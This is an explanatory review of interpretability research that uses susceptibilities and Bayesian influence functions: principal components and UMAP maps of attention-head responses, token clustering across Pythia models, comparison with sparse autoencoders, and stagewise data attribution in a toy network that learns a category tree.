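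Baker and colleagues interpret this component as word segmentation, meaning that the network has learned where words begin and end. They point out that infants also solve this problem early when they learn a language. The description is approximate, because "word end" includes whole words such as "the" when the tokenizer has split off the space before them. The category also depends on the token after y, which has no effect on the susceptibility to y.

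Predictability is a possible alternative explanation, but only if its relation to the susceptibilities is complicated. A word's ending is often nearly certain once the word has begun, while the start of the next word is hard to guess. Closing brackets and repeated pairs are also easier to predict than most tokens. But Baker and colleagues found almost no correlation between the susceptibilities of head 0:0 and the loss on each token. The same is probably true of the other heads, because the heads are so strongly correlated with each other. The estimator may also contribute, since its term from the full posterior can shift all heads in the same direction.

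### The induction circuit

The second principal component separates the heads by function. Its loadings are positive on three heads in layer 0 (the previous-token heads 0:1 and 0:4 and the current-token head 0:5) and two in layer 1 (the induction heads 1:6 and 1:7), and negative on all the others. A random choice of three heads in layer 0 and two in layer 1 would have a 1 in 1,568 chance of matching these five.

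The result also held in three more models with the same design but different random starts and different circuits. One has a single induction head, 1:0, and another has two, 1:1 and 1:3. In each model, the heads with positive loadings were the ones that Wang and colleagues had identified by other means. This agreement is the strongest evidence that the response matrix contains information about the network's internal organisation, because neither random noise nor an error that always favoured the same head numbers could produce it.

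Word ends have positive scores on this component, and induction patterns have negative scores. A negative score multiplied by a positive loading makes a negative contribution to the susceptibility, which corresponds to expression. Baker and colleagues conclude that the induction circuit tends to express induction patterns while the other heads suppress them, and that the roles are reversed for word ends.

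This conclusion is too strong. In layer 1, the second principal component typically changes a head's standardized susceptibility by less than 0.2, while the first changes it by about 1. Induction patterns have positive scores on the first, so a head in the circuit can have a positive susceptibility to them overall, like heads A and B in the invented example. Head 1:6 appears to be such a case. On patents, its susceptibilities to induction patterns lie further in the positive direction than its susceptibilities to all tokens, although the difference is smaller than for the multigram heads of layer 1. It is safer to conclude that heads in the circuit suppress induction patterns less than the other heads do, and "suppress" may mean only that a head supports these patterns less than it supports an average token.

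Average susceptibilities rise with context length, and beyond about ten tokens they rise fastest for the multigram heads 1:0 to 1:5. Baker and colleagues suggest that this is partly because a longer context contains more pairs that can repeat, so more tokens become induction patterns. They say the full explanation is unclear.

### Brackets

The match is weaker for the third principal component than for the induction circuit, as Baker and colleagues acknowledge. Right delimiters have negative scores in both layers, and five heads have notable positive loadings. Ablation experiments had already shown that three of them, 0:7, 1:3 and 1:5, help to match brackets. Head 1:4 also has a positive loading, but it is known for handling stock phrases and combinations of a verb and a particle. It also helps to predict the slashes in web addresses, which could be regarded as a kind of bracketing, but many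 heads would fit such a loose definition.

### Further checks

The susceptibilities reproduce neither the loss nor the effects of ablation. However, we should expect the low correlation with ablation even if both methods worked perfectly, because ablation isolates what one head contributes, while the susceptibilities of different heads are nearly identical.

The susceptibilities also depend on how a token is used. For head 0:0 on scientific papers, the values for the token "to" form two clusters, mostly positive when it is an ordinary word and mostly negative when it is part of a LaTeX command such as "\to". For head 1:7 on posts from Hacker News, a technology forum, a slash has a positive value in a web address and a negative one between alternatives, as in "saving/committing".

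The per-token values can also help explain a head's response to a whole dataset. The susceptibility to GitHub code is −0.040 for head 0:1 and +0.016 for head 0:0. In a sample of 163,000 tokens from GitHub, the negative values add up to about 60,000 more in magnitude for 0:1 than for 0:0. Single spaces account for 17,000 of this difference, because the sample contains 43,000 of them and their average susceptibility is −1.89 for 0:1 and −1.49 for 0:0. So the apparent special response of 0:1 to code is partly a slightly stronger response to a token that is common in code.

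Baker and colleagues drew ten different samples of 20,000 tokens per dataset to check that the principal components don't depend on the choice of tokens. The loadings hardly changed. But all the tokens share the same draws from the posterior, and an error in those draws could affect many tokens in a similar way. Redrawing the tokens can't reveal such an error, so the agreement across four models is the more important check.

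A second PCA used a different matrix, in which each row was a whole dataset at one of 29 points during training. The first principal component was again nearly uniform and explained 85.78% of the variance. The second explained 10.76% and separated head 0:1 from the multigram heads of layer 1. The induction heads stood out only on the third, which explained 1.63%. Some agreement between the two PCAs was inevitable because dataset susceptibilities are averages of per-token ones. However, no single component of the second PCA contains the whole induction circuit.

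### What the small share of variance means

In layer 1, the component that identifies the induction circuit accounts for less than half a percent of the variance. This seems worryingly low, because induction is one of the most important things this model learns and researchers have studied it more closely than anything else the model does.

Part of the explanation is that variance measures how much the susceptibilities differ across the sampled tokens, not how useful a circuit is. Induction patterns are a minority of tokens, and a response that all heads share will dominate any such table. That shared response can't distinguish between heads, so it makes sense to remove it when looking for groups of heads, as Gordon and colleagues do in their later work. Without it, the second principal component holds 39% of the remaining variance in layer 0 and 45% in layer 1. Baker and colleagues could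 have found the grouping of heads without knowing about induction, since it is the first grouping to appear after the uniform component.

The researchers needed to know about induction to name it. "Induction pattern" was one of six categories they had defined in advance, and its definition requires searching for an earlier copy of the token pair. Without that category, they would have had a group of five heads and a list of tokens with no obvious common feature. Ranking principal components by variance is also a poor guide to what matters. For example, a group of numeric tokens appears only on the fifth component when both layers are in the same matrix.

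The low share limits what one can conclude about a single head and a single token. If 99% of the variation is common to all heads in a layer, a strongly positive value for head 1:5 on a token is weak evidence that 1:5 responds to that token differently from other heads. The useful information is in the small differences between heads, and an error that affects one head slightly more than another can easily distort them. Baker and colleagues do not expect PCA alone to be enough for larger models, because these models learn more patterns and more complicated ones.

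### A map of the tokens at four points in training

PCA can only find straight directions, so Wang and colleagues used a method called UMAP in *Embryology of a Language Model*. UMAP finds each token's nearest neighbours in the original space, which has 16 dimensions, one for each head. It then arranges the tokens in two or three dimensions so that neighbours, which have similar susceptibilities, stay close together.

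Wang and colleagues mapped 260,000 tokens, 20,000 from each of 13 datasets, and coloured them by pattern. They added categories for numbers and for formatting, which includes punctuation. The paper's name comes from biology, where researchers use UMAP to follow how an embryo's cells differentiate. At the end of training, the map looks like a long striped body, which Wang and colleagues call the rainbow serpent.

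The body is long and thin because the first principal component explains most of the variance. With both layers in one matrix, it explains 95.19% and the second component explains 2.62%. Tokens with positive susceptibilities across the heads lie at one end of the body, and tokens with negative susceptibilities lie at the other. The second component runs across the body, from induction patterns on one side to word ends on the other.

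| Training step | Appearance of the map |
| --- | --- |
| 900 | very thin, with the patterns mixed together |
| 9,000 | many word starts and word ends have moved towards opposite ends, but most of the body is still mixed, and a group of space tokens has separated from it |
| 17,500 | thicker, with induction patterns and word ends on opposite sides; the space tokens have rejoined the body at one end |
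| 49,900 | clearly striped; the space tokens form a fin that joins the body in two places |

At step 900, the first principal component held 98.81% of the variance. The share held by the other components roughly quadrupled during training, from 1.2% to 4.8%. The heads' responses differ more at the end of training than at the beginning, although the heads still have most of their response in common.

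Finer distinctions also appear on the final map. Capitalized words that begin sentences, numbers from mathematics problems, and tabs from code and web pages each form a streak. "The", "to" and "and" lie along the edge opposite the induction patterns. Wang and colleagues note that induction patterns tend to involve words with more specific content.

### When the induction circuit appears

Earlier work had already dated the formation of the induction circuit, so Wang and colleagues could compare the timing. One older measure, the prefix-matching score, measures how strongly a head attends to the token that followed an earlier copy of the current token. Another, the in-context learning score, measures how much better the model predicts tokens late in the context than early ones. Hoogland and colleagues had found that both scores change mostly during stage LM4. A third measure, K-composition,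 is calculated from the weights alone and describes how much an induction head relies on the output of a previous-token head when selecting where to attend.

| Measure | Timing |
| --- | --- |
| K-composition | rises gradually from about step 2,000, with a change of slope near 8,500 |
| Average susceptibility to induction patterns | small and negative until about step 2,000, then rises slowly, and rapidly from some point before 10,000 |
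| Prefix-matching and in-context learning scores | change mostly between steps 8,500 and 17,000 |
| Second principal component's share of the variance among induction tokens | 2.3% at step 9,000 and 6.4% at step 17,500 |

The susceptibilities begin to change at about the same time as K-composition and well before the model's behaviour does. They might be an early sign of the circuit, but the evidence is weak. Average susceptibilities to several other patterns also change quickly between steps 900 and 9,000, as word starts and word ends move apart, so the early rise for induction patterns could be part of this general reorganisation. The rise also occurs in both layers, which resembles the response common to all heads more than the contrast between the circuit's heads and the others.

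During the growth from 2.3% to 6.4%, induction tokens spread out along the second principal component relative to other tokens, and they stayed spread out until the end of training. Wang and colleagues attribute the thickening of the serpent to this spread and regard the thickening as the visible sign of the new circuit.

However, this component differs somewhat from the one that Baker and colleagues found in each layer separately. With both layers in one matrix, its loadings are broadly positive in layer 0 and negative in layer 1. In layer 0 they are largest on the previous-token and current-token heads, and in layer 1 they are least negative on the induction heads. So the component partly measures a difference between the layers, and some of its growth may come from an increase in that difference. Tracking each layer's second principal component through training would separate this increase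 from changes within each layer.

### The spacing fin

The map also contained a fin of spacing tokens, which nobody had looked for. Spacing tokens make up about 42,000 of the 260,000 tokens. At step 900, they are spread evenly along the body, but later many of them form the fin, which juts out from it. The fin consists of the spacing tokens that come directly after other spacing tokens, for example in indented code. Tokens farther out along the fin have more spaces before them. Some at the edge follow hundreds of others, and the longest run is 665.

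No such grouping appeared in the head classifications or the earlier study of training stages. Wang and colleagues suggest that the model has learned to distinguish and count spaces, possibly using many heads. They have no explanation of how this would work, whereas for induction one can name the heads and describe what each passes on. Later researchers have deliberately altered the fin by changing the training data.

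The evidence for a systematic ordering is good. Wang and colleagues grouped spacing tokens by the number of spaces before them and averaged the susceptibilities in each group. The averages for the individual heads changed with the number of spaces. They were calculated from the original susceptibilities, so UMAP could not have created the effect.

The evidence for counting is weaker. Another space is much easier to predict after fifty spaces than after one, so the ordering might reflect the model's growing confidence. One could test this by comparing spaces that the model predicts equally well but that follow runs of different lengths. If their susceptibilities still differed, counting would be more plausible. Ablating the heads that respond most to long runs would be another test.

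The tokenizer probably also makes the fin more prominent. It encodes many spaces as separate tokens, so a long indentation can consist of dozens of them. If it encoded the whole indentation as one token, the model would have little to count.

### How far to trust the maps

No flat drawing can preserve all the distances between points in 16 dimensions. UMAP mainly preserves neighbourhoods, so the distance between two far-apart regions of the map has little meaning. It also tends to draw all regions as equally dense, and it can split a continuous group of points into separate clusters if the number of neighbours is set too low.

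Wang and colleagues varied UMAP's number of neighbours from 15 to the equivalent of 8,000 and dismissed any feature that did not appear in every version. Changing how tightly UMAP may pack neighbouring points made no substantial difference. For the serpent's length and thickness, they cite the principal components, which don't depend on UMAP. More generally, they reply to critics that they rely only on large features that follow from which points are near each other.

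This reply works better for the stripes and the thickening, which PCA and the average susceptibilities for each pattern support, than for the size of the fin, which they do not. On a plot of the first three principal components, the fin's tokens form the densest cluster of spacing tokens rather than a fin. Wang and colleagues infer that what distinguishes these tokens lies in the fourth and later components, each of which holds at most 0.33% of the variance. A method that evens out density will enlarge a dense cluster, so the fin's large area on the map is not evidence that it is important to the model.

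It is also uncertain whether a group leaves the body and later rejoins it. At step 9,000 the group stayed separate when the number of neighbours rose from 45 to 125, which makes a simple artefact less likely. All four models have a fin by the end of training, but only one of the three additional models showed a similar separation. Wang and colleagues did not examine those models as closely and do not know why they differ.

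Gordon and colleagues later avoided most of these problems by using UMAP only for illustration. They looked for groups of tokens in the original susceptibility space, which has one dimension per head.

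## Clusters of similar tokens in larger language models

Principal component analysis (PCA) has too few directions to give each pattern in text its own. Suppose twelve tight groups of points lie in a plane like the hours on a clock face. PCA describes them with two axes, neither of which identifies any single group, but a clustering method can find all twelve. The same problem arises in a few dozen dimensions when a model responds to hundreds of patterns.

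Gordon and colleagues use such a method. If the theory of modes is right, tokens that follow their contexts for similar reasons should form groups, however many patterns the model has learned. Inferring similar reasons from a shared cluster is less reliable, because one cluster can contain several patterns. Different mixtures of modes can add up to the same susceptibilities, and patterns that the model doesn't distinguish will have the same susceptibilities.

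### Building the clusters

The main study used Pythia-14M and 60,000 tokens in context from each of 13 parts of the Pile, or 780,000 in total. Each token has 32 susceptibilities, one per component. Gordon and colleagues describe the components as attention heads, but Pythia-14M has only 24 heads. The total would be 32 if they also measured the six MLPs, the embedding matrix that turns tokens into vectors, and the unembedding matrix that turns vectors into scores for the next token. Counting components this way also gives the right number for all five larger models in the study.

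Before any normalization across components, the first principal component explains 71% of the variance, compared with 95% in the small transformer. Gordon and colleagues standardize each component's values and then subtract each token's mean across components. With three components, for example, subtracting the mean turns both of the standardized rows (2, 2, −1) and (5, 5, 2) into (1, 1, −2). Two tokens can therefore share a cluster even if one has much higher values overall, as long as their values vary across components in a similar way.

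The next step is to link each token to the 45 others with the most similar vectors. The weight of a link is exp(−d²/(σ₁σ₂)), where d is the distance between the two tokens and each σ is the distance from one of them to its own 45th neighbour. If σ₁ and σ₂ are both 2 and d is 1, the weight is 0.78. The weight stays the same if all three distances are ten times larger, so clusters can form in sparse regions as well as dense ones.

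Conductance measures how poorly a set of tokens is separated from the rest of this graph. For a set smaller than half the graph, it is the weight of the links that leave the set divided by the total link weight of its members. Suppose the links inside a set have a total weight of 45 and the links leaving it have a total weight of 10. Each inside link counts twice, once for each end, so the conductance is 10/(2 × 45 + 10) = 0.1. For 1,000 tokens picked at random, almost every link leads outside the set, so the conductance is about 0.999.

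To find sets with low conductance, the algorithm picks a random token as a seed and starts a random walk along the links. At each step, the walk jumps back to the seed with probability 0.001. This is a version of PageRank, Google's algorithm for ranking web pages. The algorithm ranks roughly 10,000 tokens by how often the walk visits them, then cuts the ranking where the set of tokens above the cut has the lowest conductance.

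If more than 99% of the ranked tokens are above the cut, the seed was in the dense main body of the data, and the algorithm stops using those tokens as seeds. It treats a set of fewer than 20 tokens as an isolated point and keeps any other set as a cluster. The search ends when fewer than 0.1% of the tokens remain as possible seeds.

This procedure found 510 clusters in Pythia-14M, averaging 976 tokens each. Together they cover at most 64% of the sampled tokens.

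### One cluster, from tokens to label

Cluster 294 has 312 tokens, including "March" in "In March 2014", "December" in "last December" and "September" in "On September 15". The algorithm grouped them because upweighting any of them in its context produces a similar profile of responses across the 32 components. It had no access to the words' spelling or meaning.

Claude Opus 4.5, a language model, then described each cluster, and the researchers reviewed the descriptions by hand. The full list describes cluster 294 as months of the year after prepositions such as "in" and "on", but elsewhere the paper labels it "Months and seasons". The broader label fits better because the sampled tokens also include "18 December 2004" and "denied June 1", where no preposition comes before the month.

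Gordon and colleagues inspected 30 tokens drawn at random from the cluster to check whether it has a single theme. Twenty-four fitted the theme, two did not, and four were unclear. The exceptions were often related to dates, such as a year or the word "date".

### From grammar to quirks of the dataset

The clusters range from general features of English to patterns that exist only because of how someone assembled the Pile.

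| Pattern | Typical tokens | Where it occurs |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Prepositions after passive or descriptive phrases | to, on, by, in | general English |
| Modal verbs after a subject | will, must, should | general English |
| Words that mark a logical step | thus, therefore, hence | technical and scientific text |
| Variables after a multiplication sign | h, u, y | automatically generated mathematics problems |
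| Answers on a new line | True, False | the same mathematics problems |
| Comma after "ECT" in a list of addresses | a comma | emails from the company Enron |
| The number in "DSP16" | 16 | function names in code from GitHub |

Identical tokens can be in different clusters. An asterisk used for multiplication is separate from one that marks italics, and "00" in a time of day is separate from "00" in a hexadecimal number. Opening and closing quotation marks are also in separate clusters. Different tokens can also share a cluster, as the variables h, u and y do. Gordon and colleagues conclude that susceptibilities reflect what a token does as well as which token it is.

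The evidence for this is good but has a confound. Multiplication signs come mostly from the mathematics problems and italics markers mostly from scientific papers, so tokens that differ in function usually also come from different types of document. A stronger test would compare tokens that have the same function in different datasets, or different functions in one dataset. Comparing the two kinds of quotation mark comes closer to such a test, since both occur in ordinary prose.

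The identity of the token still matters. Cluster 217 consists mainly of the names inside closing HTML tags, including "b" for bold text, but it also contains the "b" in citation codes from medical papers. These two uses share little besides the letter and the rigid format around it.

Some clusters correspond to successive parts of one structure. HTML has separate clusters for the opening bracket, tag name, attribute and closing tag. The mathematics problems have clusters for "Let", the variable it introduces, the question and the answer. Gordon and colleagues suggest that such networks of clusters reflect interacting structure in the model, but they inferred the networks from the labels and did not test whether the components involved interact.

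### What the loss contributes

Random changes to the weights might produce the same clusters even if the loss had no effect on those changes. To test this, Gordon and colleagues set nβ to zero, which removes the loss from the sampling distribution and leaves a Gaussian centered on the trained weights.

| | With the loss | Without the loss |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Variance explained by the first principal component | 71% | 87% |
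| Clusters found | 510 | 288 |
| Average cluster size | 976 | 567 |
| Average entropy of the tokens in a cluster | 1.23 | 0.94 |

Entropy measures variety, and it is zero if a cluster contains only one kind of token. The shape of the loss adds information, because without the loss the clusters are fewer, smaller and less varied, and opening and closing quotation marks no longer separate.

But 288 clusters remain, which suggests that much of the grouping depends only on which losses move together when the weights change at random. The susceptibility estimates are linear in each token's recorded losses, so two tokens whose losses rise and fall together over the same draws will get similar estimates, even if those draws represent the posterior badly. The clusters are therefore less sensitive to sampling error than the individual values, but finding them is only weak evidence that the sampler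 works correctly.

### How much depends on the labeller

The algorithm groups tokens without using labels, so Claude Opus 4.5 could not have invented the clusters. But the claim that all 510 clusters are interpretable depends on the labels, and two clusters have no usable label. The list gives "No description available" for cluster 84 and "Not clear" for cluster 201.

The detailed check covers 30 tokens from each of 12 clusters. Gordon and colleagues chose some of these clusters at random and others because they had varied tokens or illustrated a type of pattern. In seven of the 12, including all the randomly chosen ones, more than 90% of the tokens fitted the theme. The lowest score was for a cluster of capital letters, where 15 of the 27 tokens that could be judged fitted. These scores are high, but 12 clusters, only some chosen at random, are limited evidence for a claim about 510 clusters.

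The themes used in the check could also be broader than the clusters' labels. In the full list, the label for cluster 217 mentions only HTML and XML tags, but the check used the theme "tags or citations", and 28 of the 30 tokens (93%) passed. At least four of those 28 are citations, so the score under the original label would be at most 80%. A stricter test would fix the label first, then ask a judge to use it to pick out the cluster's remaining tokens from a mixture that includes similar tokens from elsewhere.

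The 510 clusters also do not all represent distinct patterns. Clusters 210 and 331 have the same label, which describes the "d" in American legal citations such as "F.2d". Three clusters contain opening brackets after function names in the mathematics problems. The published algorithm removes a cluster's tokens from the pool of seeds but not from the graph, so its steps allow clusters to overlap. Gordon and colleagues, however, describe each token as belonging to exactly one cluster. Some near-duplicates may instead differ in ways that the labels miss.

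### Comparison with sparse autoencoders

Sparse autoencoders offer a check that doesn't depend on labels. As a language model processes text, it keeps a vector of numbers, called activations, for each token. A sparse autoencoder is a second, smaller network that rewrites this vector as a combination of a few features from a large dictionary. If a is the activation vector, the feature strengths z and the reconstruction â are

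z = ReLU(W_enc(a − b_dec) + b_enc)

â = W_dec z + b_dec

where the matrices W and the vectors b are learned, and ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Training makes â close to a while keeping most entries of z at zero. Researchers then interpret a feature by looking at the texts in which it is active. Features come from the activations at one setting of the weights, whereas susceptibilities come from changes in the loss as the weights move.

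No trained autoencoders were available for Pythia-14M, so Gordon and colleagues used existing ones for Pythia-70M. They searched 98,304 features, 32,768 in each of three layers. They sampled up to 30 tokens from each cluster and took a window of about 60 tokens around each one. A feature counts as unusually active on a sampled token if its strength there is at least 0.1 and reaches the 90th percentile for the window. It matches the cluster if it is unusually active on at least 80% of the sampled tokens.

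By this rule, 259 of the 510 clusters (50.8%) have a match. The cluster of "True" and "False" answers matches a feature that is unusually active on 90% of the cluster's tokens. As a baseline, Gordon and colleagues applied the same measure to tokens from 20 other clusters chosen at random, and the feature was unusually active on only 0.2% of those tokens. For one of the clusters of opening brackets, the matched feature scores 93.3%, against a baseline of 4.3%. Almost all the matched features have baselines below 5%.

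Random noise can't explain these matches. If a feature's strength were unrelated to the chosen token, it would reach the 90th percentile on that token about 10% of the time. The chance of it doing so on at least 24 of 30 tokens is less than 1 in 10^15, which is negligible even after a search through 98,304 features.

A more realistic alternative is that almost any consistent group of tokens has a match. A feature that responds to the word "and" will match any cluster made up of "and", however that cluster was found. The 5% baselines don't address this, because they measure how specific each feature is, not how often an arbitrary group would have a match. Applying the matching rule to groups formed without susceptibilities, such as all the commas from one dataset, would test this. Without that comparison, it is hard to say whether 50.8% is high or low.

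A matching feature also isn't always specific to the cluster's own pattern. The list matches layer-3 feature 1,074 to four very different clusters: the "D" in "DSP16", the variable v after "Let", the word "usepackage" in LaTeX documents and a separator in Enron addresses. This feature may respond to rigid, repetitive text in general. Its baseline could still be low, because a feature active on four of about 500 clusters and nowhere else would have an average baseline below 1%.

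A match shows that the tokens in a group also have something in common in a related model's activations. This is useful evidence because the two methods measure such different things. But both models were trained on the Pile, so both methods could be detecting the same regularity in the text. Gordon and colleagues did not intervene on any feature or component to show that the model uses it for a given pattern. Their list also doesn't include the components that distinguish each cluster, so the clusters show how the data is grouped more clearly than where the related structure is in the network.

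Autoencoders do not necessarily miss the structure in the unmatched half of the clusters. The cluster of months has an obvious theme but no match, perhaps because different features respond to different months and none reaches 80% alone. Gordon and colleagues point out that several features are usually active on one token, while their algorithm puts each token in one cluster. The autoencoders also came from a different model. Small differences in the sampled tokens may also affect matching, since two of the three clusters of brackets after function names match the same feature and the third has no match. Some unmatched clusters may be mixtures.

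### Larger Pythia models

Gordon and colleagues repeated the clustering on five more models, using the same tokens.

| Parameters | Clusters found | Components measured |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 14 million | 510 | 32 |
| 31 million | 358 | 56 |
| 70 million | 254 | 56 |
| 160 million | 311 | 158 |
| 410 million | 241 | 410 |
| 1.4 billion | 249 | 410 |

The larger models have learned more patterns, but the method found fewer clusters in them. Almost all of these clusters were interpretable, and most of their patterns had already appeared in Pythia-14M. Gordon and colleagues suggest that sampling is harder in larger models, that distances become noisier with more dimensions, and that responses to more modes may blur the groups together. They propose using dictionary learning, the idea behind sparse autoencoders, to separate overlapping responses. Unlike their clustering method, it would allow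 one token to belong to several patterns.

They also tested whether the 510 clusters from Pythia-14M are still clusters in the larger models. For each model, they built a new graph from its susceptibilities and computed the conductance of those clusters. The values were clearly below 1 in every model up to 1.4 billion parameters, whereas random sets of tokens had values near 1.

This makes it unlikely that the clusters are accidents of one model or one sampling run. However, random sets are a weak baseline, because many clusters consist of a single token in similar contexts and would probably be fairly coherent in any competent language model. Comparing each cluster with other uses of the same token, for example multiplication signs with asterisks that mark italics, could show whether the larger models share the finer distinctions.

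The sampling may also be less reliable at this size. Ji, Wang and Sun (2026), in *Bridging Singular Learning Theory and Mechanistic Interpretability at the Billion-Parameter Scale*, found that standard SGLD settings moved the weights of Pythia-1B by several times their typical size and changed its predictions. It is not known whether the settings Gordon and colleagues used do the same. If they do, the susceptibilities of the larger models partly describe networks that no longer behave like the trained models.

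### Beyond clusters

In 2026, Ji and colleagues estimated the Fisher information and learning coefficients of 144 components in Pythia-1B, but did not compute susceptibilities. They used interventions to identify a circuit that matches brackets, then compared these estimates for each component with the effect of ablating it. From one training checkpoint to the next, changes in the total Fisher information had a median correlation of 0.51 with changes in the ablation effect. When they replaced each component's own ablation effect with the median for the whole model, the correlation was still 0.50, so most of the agreement comes from a trend that all components share. They also cite estimates of the learning coefficient for Pythia models with up to 6.9 billion parameters.

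The largest cited application is the 9-billion-parameter reward model in *Patterning in Practice*. A reward model scores a chatbot's responses and learns from preference pairs, each with a preferred and a rejected response to the same prompt. The study computed susceptibilities, but its observables were the model's losses on parts of a benchmark, with no reference to individual components. It estimated how extra weight on each of 74,508 preference pairs would change those losses, giving three or fifteen numbers per pair. These estimates are closer to a Bayesian influence function than to the component susceptibilities behind the clusters. The study shows that such estimates are feasible at 9 billion parameters, but it doesn't test whether clusters like those in Pythia exist at that scale.

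It did, however, find one group of training examples with exactly the same susceptibilities. These 2,504 pairs had been cut off before the end of the prompt, which left the preferred and rejected responses identical. The loss on a pair depends only on the difference between the two responses' scores, which is zero for these pairs, so their loss is always log 2 (about 0.69), whatever the weights are. A constant has zero covariance with any f, so the susceptibility −Cov[f, ℓ − L] reduces to Cov[f, L], which is the same for every such pair and usually not zero. The researchers removed these pairs before using the susceptibilities to reweight the data.

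## Why the influence of one example on another changes during training

Most of the influence scores discussed so far describe a network at the end of training. A half-trained network may respond to the same text differently. In *Influence Dynamics and Stagewise Data Attribution*, Lee, Smith and colleagues (2025) therefore compute the BIF at a series of checkpoints to find out which examples matter and when, a method they call stagewise data attribution.

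Some older methods also follow an example through training, but they add up its effects into a single score. If an example lowers the loss on a query by 0.3 early in training and raises it by 0.3 later, the total is zero, and the example looks irrelevant. The BIF measures influence at a single checkpoint, so early and later effects don't cancel. It is also defined for an example that the network has not yet encountered. That example has weight 0 instead of 1, and the derivative with respect to this weight describes the effect of introducing the example.

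### A posterior split between two solutions

In Watanabe's free energy picture, the posterior can switch from one region of weight space to another as the amount of data grows. Near the switch, both regions hold a substantial share of the probability. Call the regions U and V, let p be the share in U, and let Δᵢ be the average loss on example i in U minus its average loss in V. The law of total covariance, a standard identity in probability theory, gives

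Cov[ℓᵢ, ℓⱼ] = p · Cov_U[ℓᵢ, ℓⱼ] + (1 − p) · Cov_V[ℓᵢ, ℓⱼ] + p(1 − p) · ΔᵢΔⱼ

The terms with Cov_U and Cov_V add up to the average covariance within a phase, where "phase" means one of the two regions. The last term is the covariance between phases, which arises because both losses jump when the weights move from one region to the other.

Suppose the covariance is 0.1 within each region, Δᵢ is 1.5 and Δⱼ is −1. Example i then has a lower loss in V, and example j has a lower loss in U.

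| Share in U (p) | Within-phase part | Between-phase part | Total covariance | Effect of example i on example j |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.95 | 0.1 | −0.071 | 0.029 | helps |
| 0.5 | 0.1 | −0.375 | −0.275 | harms |
| 0.05 | 0.1 | −0.071 | 0.029 | helps |

The BIF is the negative of the covariance, so it rises from −0.029 to +0.275 and then falls back. Extra weight on example i moves probability from U to V, where the loss on j is higher. When nearly all the probability is in one region, little of it can move, and the within-phase part determines the sign.

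Example i harms example j while p is between 0.93 and 0.07. How long that lasts depends on how fast the posterior switches. In the earlier case of two regions whose losses differ by 0.01 and whose learning coefficients differ by 5, it would start at about 3,900 samples and end at about 4,500.

Lee and colleagues derive two predictions from the formula. One is that influence can change sign during training. The change is temporary if it comes from the between-phase part, as in the table. It can also be permanent, for instance if the covariance is 0.1 within U and −0.1 within V.

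The other prediction is that influence can peak at a transition, because p(1 − p) is largest at p = 0.5. But if the two within-phase covariances differ by more than the size of ΔᵢΔⱼ, the total moves from one to the other without peaking. Where there is a peak, it is largest for the examples whose losses differ most between the phases. Those examples would indicate what the network had learned, so the BIF would help interpret a transition as well as date it.

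### A network that learns a family tree

The first test used a problem that Andrew Saxe and colleagues had devised to study how categories develop. The problem is small enough for exact calculation. A network receives the identity of one of eight living things, including a dog, a cat, a sparrow and a pine, and has to output which of 15 features that living thing has. The network has two layers of weights with 50 hidden units between them and no nonlinear functions, so its output is the input multiplied by two matrices in turn.

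The features follow a tree. Living things divide into animals and plants, animals into mammals and birds, and mammals into dogs and cats. A singular value decomposition of the correct answers gives one mode for each distinction in the tree. If training starts from small weights, the strength g of a mode grows as

g(t) = s · e^(2st/τ) / (e^(2st/τ) − 1 + s/g₀)

where s is the mode's final strength, g₀ is its initial strength, and τ sets the time scale. The curve stays near zero, rises fairly quickly, and levels off at s. A mode with twice the final strength takes roughly half as long to rise. Broad distinctions have stronger modes than fine ones, so the network learns to separate animals from plants first, then mammals from birds, and finally dogs from cats.

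Lee and colleagues trained the network for 10,000 epochs, with one step on all eight objects per epoch, and tracked the influence of "dog" on the others. While the network was learning to separate animals from plants, "dog" helped with "sparrow" and harmed "pine". When it began to separate mammals from birds, "dog" started to harm "sparrow". The harm to "cat" peaked later, at around epoch 6,000. These peaks coincided with when the network's internal representations of the objects diverged.

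### Comparing the BIF with retraining

Three measurements of how "dog" influences the other objects rise and fall in a similar way during training and change sign. The first is the BIF, estimated by SGLD at each checkpoint. The second is an analytical influence, derived by calculating how a slightly lower weight on "dog" would change the modes and their learning curves. The third is leave-one-out retraining, which means training the network again without "dog" and recording how the loss on every other object differs at each epoch.

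The agreement between the BIF and retraining is less impressive than it looks, because Lee and colleagues tried many sampler settings and plotted the ones that gave the highest correlation. But the correlation varied smoothly with the settings, so the plotted result is unlikely to be due to chance.

Leave-one-out retraining measures the accumulated effect of never having encountered "dog", while the BIF at epoch 6,000 measures the effect of a small change in the weight given to "dog" around the current network. A peak in the retraining curve can also come simply from a delay, because anything that delays a learning step will produce a peak at that step. Suppose the loss on "sparrow" falls by 1 over 1,000 epochs, and removing "dog" delays the fall by 50 epochs. The two loss curves then differ by about 0.05 during the fall and hardly at all before or after it.

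In an experiment closer to what the BIF measures, Lee and colleagues removed "dog" for only 100 epochs, starting at a different point in each run, and added up the change in the other objects' losses over those epochs. For "cat", removal was most harmful at around epoch 3,000 and most beneficial at around epoch 6,000, when the BIF is most positive. For "sparrow", the critical period came earlier. The BIF therefore predicts when "dog" has its largest immediate effect. The experiment does not test whether a brief removal changes the final network, because the measurement stops when "dog" returns.

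### Peaks and sign changes without two phases

A calculation that uses only gradients suggests that these results could occur without a split posterior, so they don't necessarily confirm the argument based on one. Gradient similarity, the crudest of the scores that Kreer and colleagues compared with the BIF, is the inner product of two examples' loss gradients at a single set of weights. If it is positive, a small training step on one example lowers the loss on the other.

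In the toy network, each object has its own first-layer weights, so "dog" and "sparrow" share only the second layer. If the loss is half the squared error, the gradient similarity there is

(e_dog · e_sparrow) × (h_dog · h_sparrow)

where e is the error, the correct features minus the network's output, and h is the vector of hidden activations. Suppose that there is one feature for each group in the tree, counting each object as a group of its own, which gives the right total of 1 + 2 + 4 + 8 = 15. Suppose also that the two layers have equal strength in each mode and that the network learns one mode at a time, beginning with the features that vary least between objects.

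| What the network has learned | Product of errors | Product of hidden activations | Gradient similarity |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| nothing yet | 2.00 | near 0 | near 0, positive |
| half of the mode common to all living things | 0.59 | 0.24 | 0.14 |
| that mode, and animals against plants | −0.75 | 0.82 | −0.61 |
| also half of mammals against birds | −0.19 | 0.60 | −0.11 |
| also the rest of mammals against birds | 0 | 0.38 | 0 |

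At first, the network has not learned the features that "dog" and "sparrow" share, so a training step on "dog" also improves its output for "sparrow". Once it has learned these shared features, the remaining errors point in opposite directions, because "dog" needs mammal features and "sparrow" needs bird features. The hidden activations for the two are still similar, so a step on "dog" pushes the output for "sparrow" towards mammal features. This harm peaks just as the network begins to separate mammals from birds, and disappears once it has separated them. By the same calculation, the harm to "pine" peaks earlier and the harm to "cat" peaks later.

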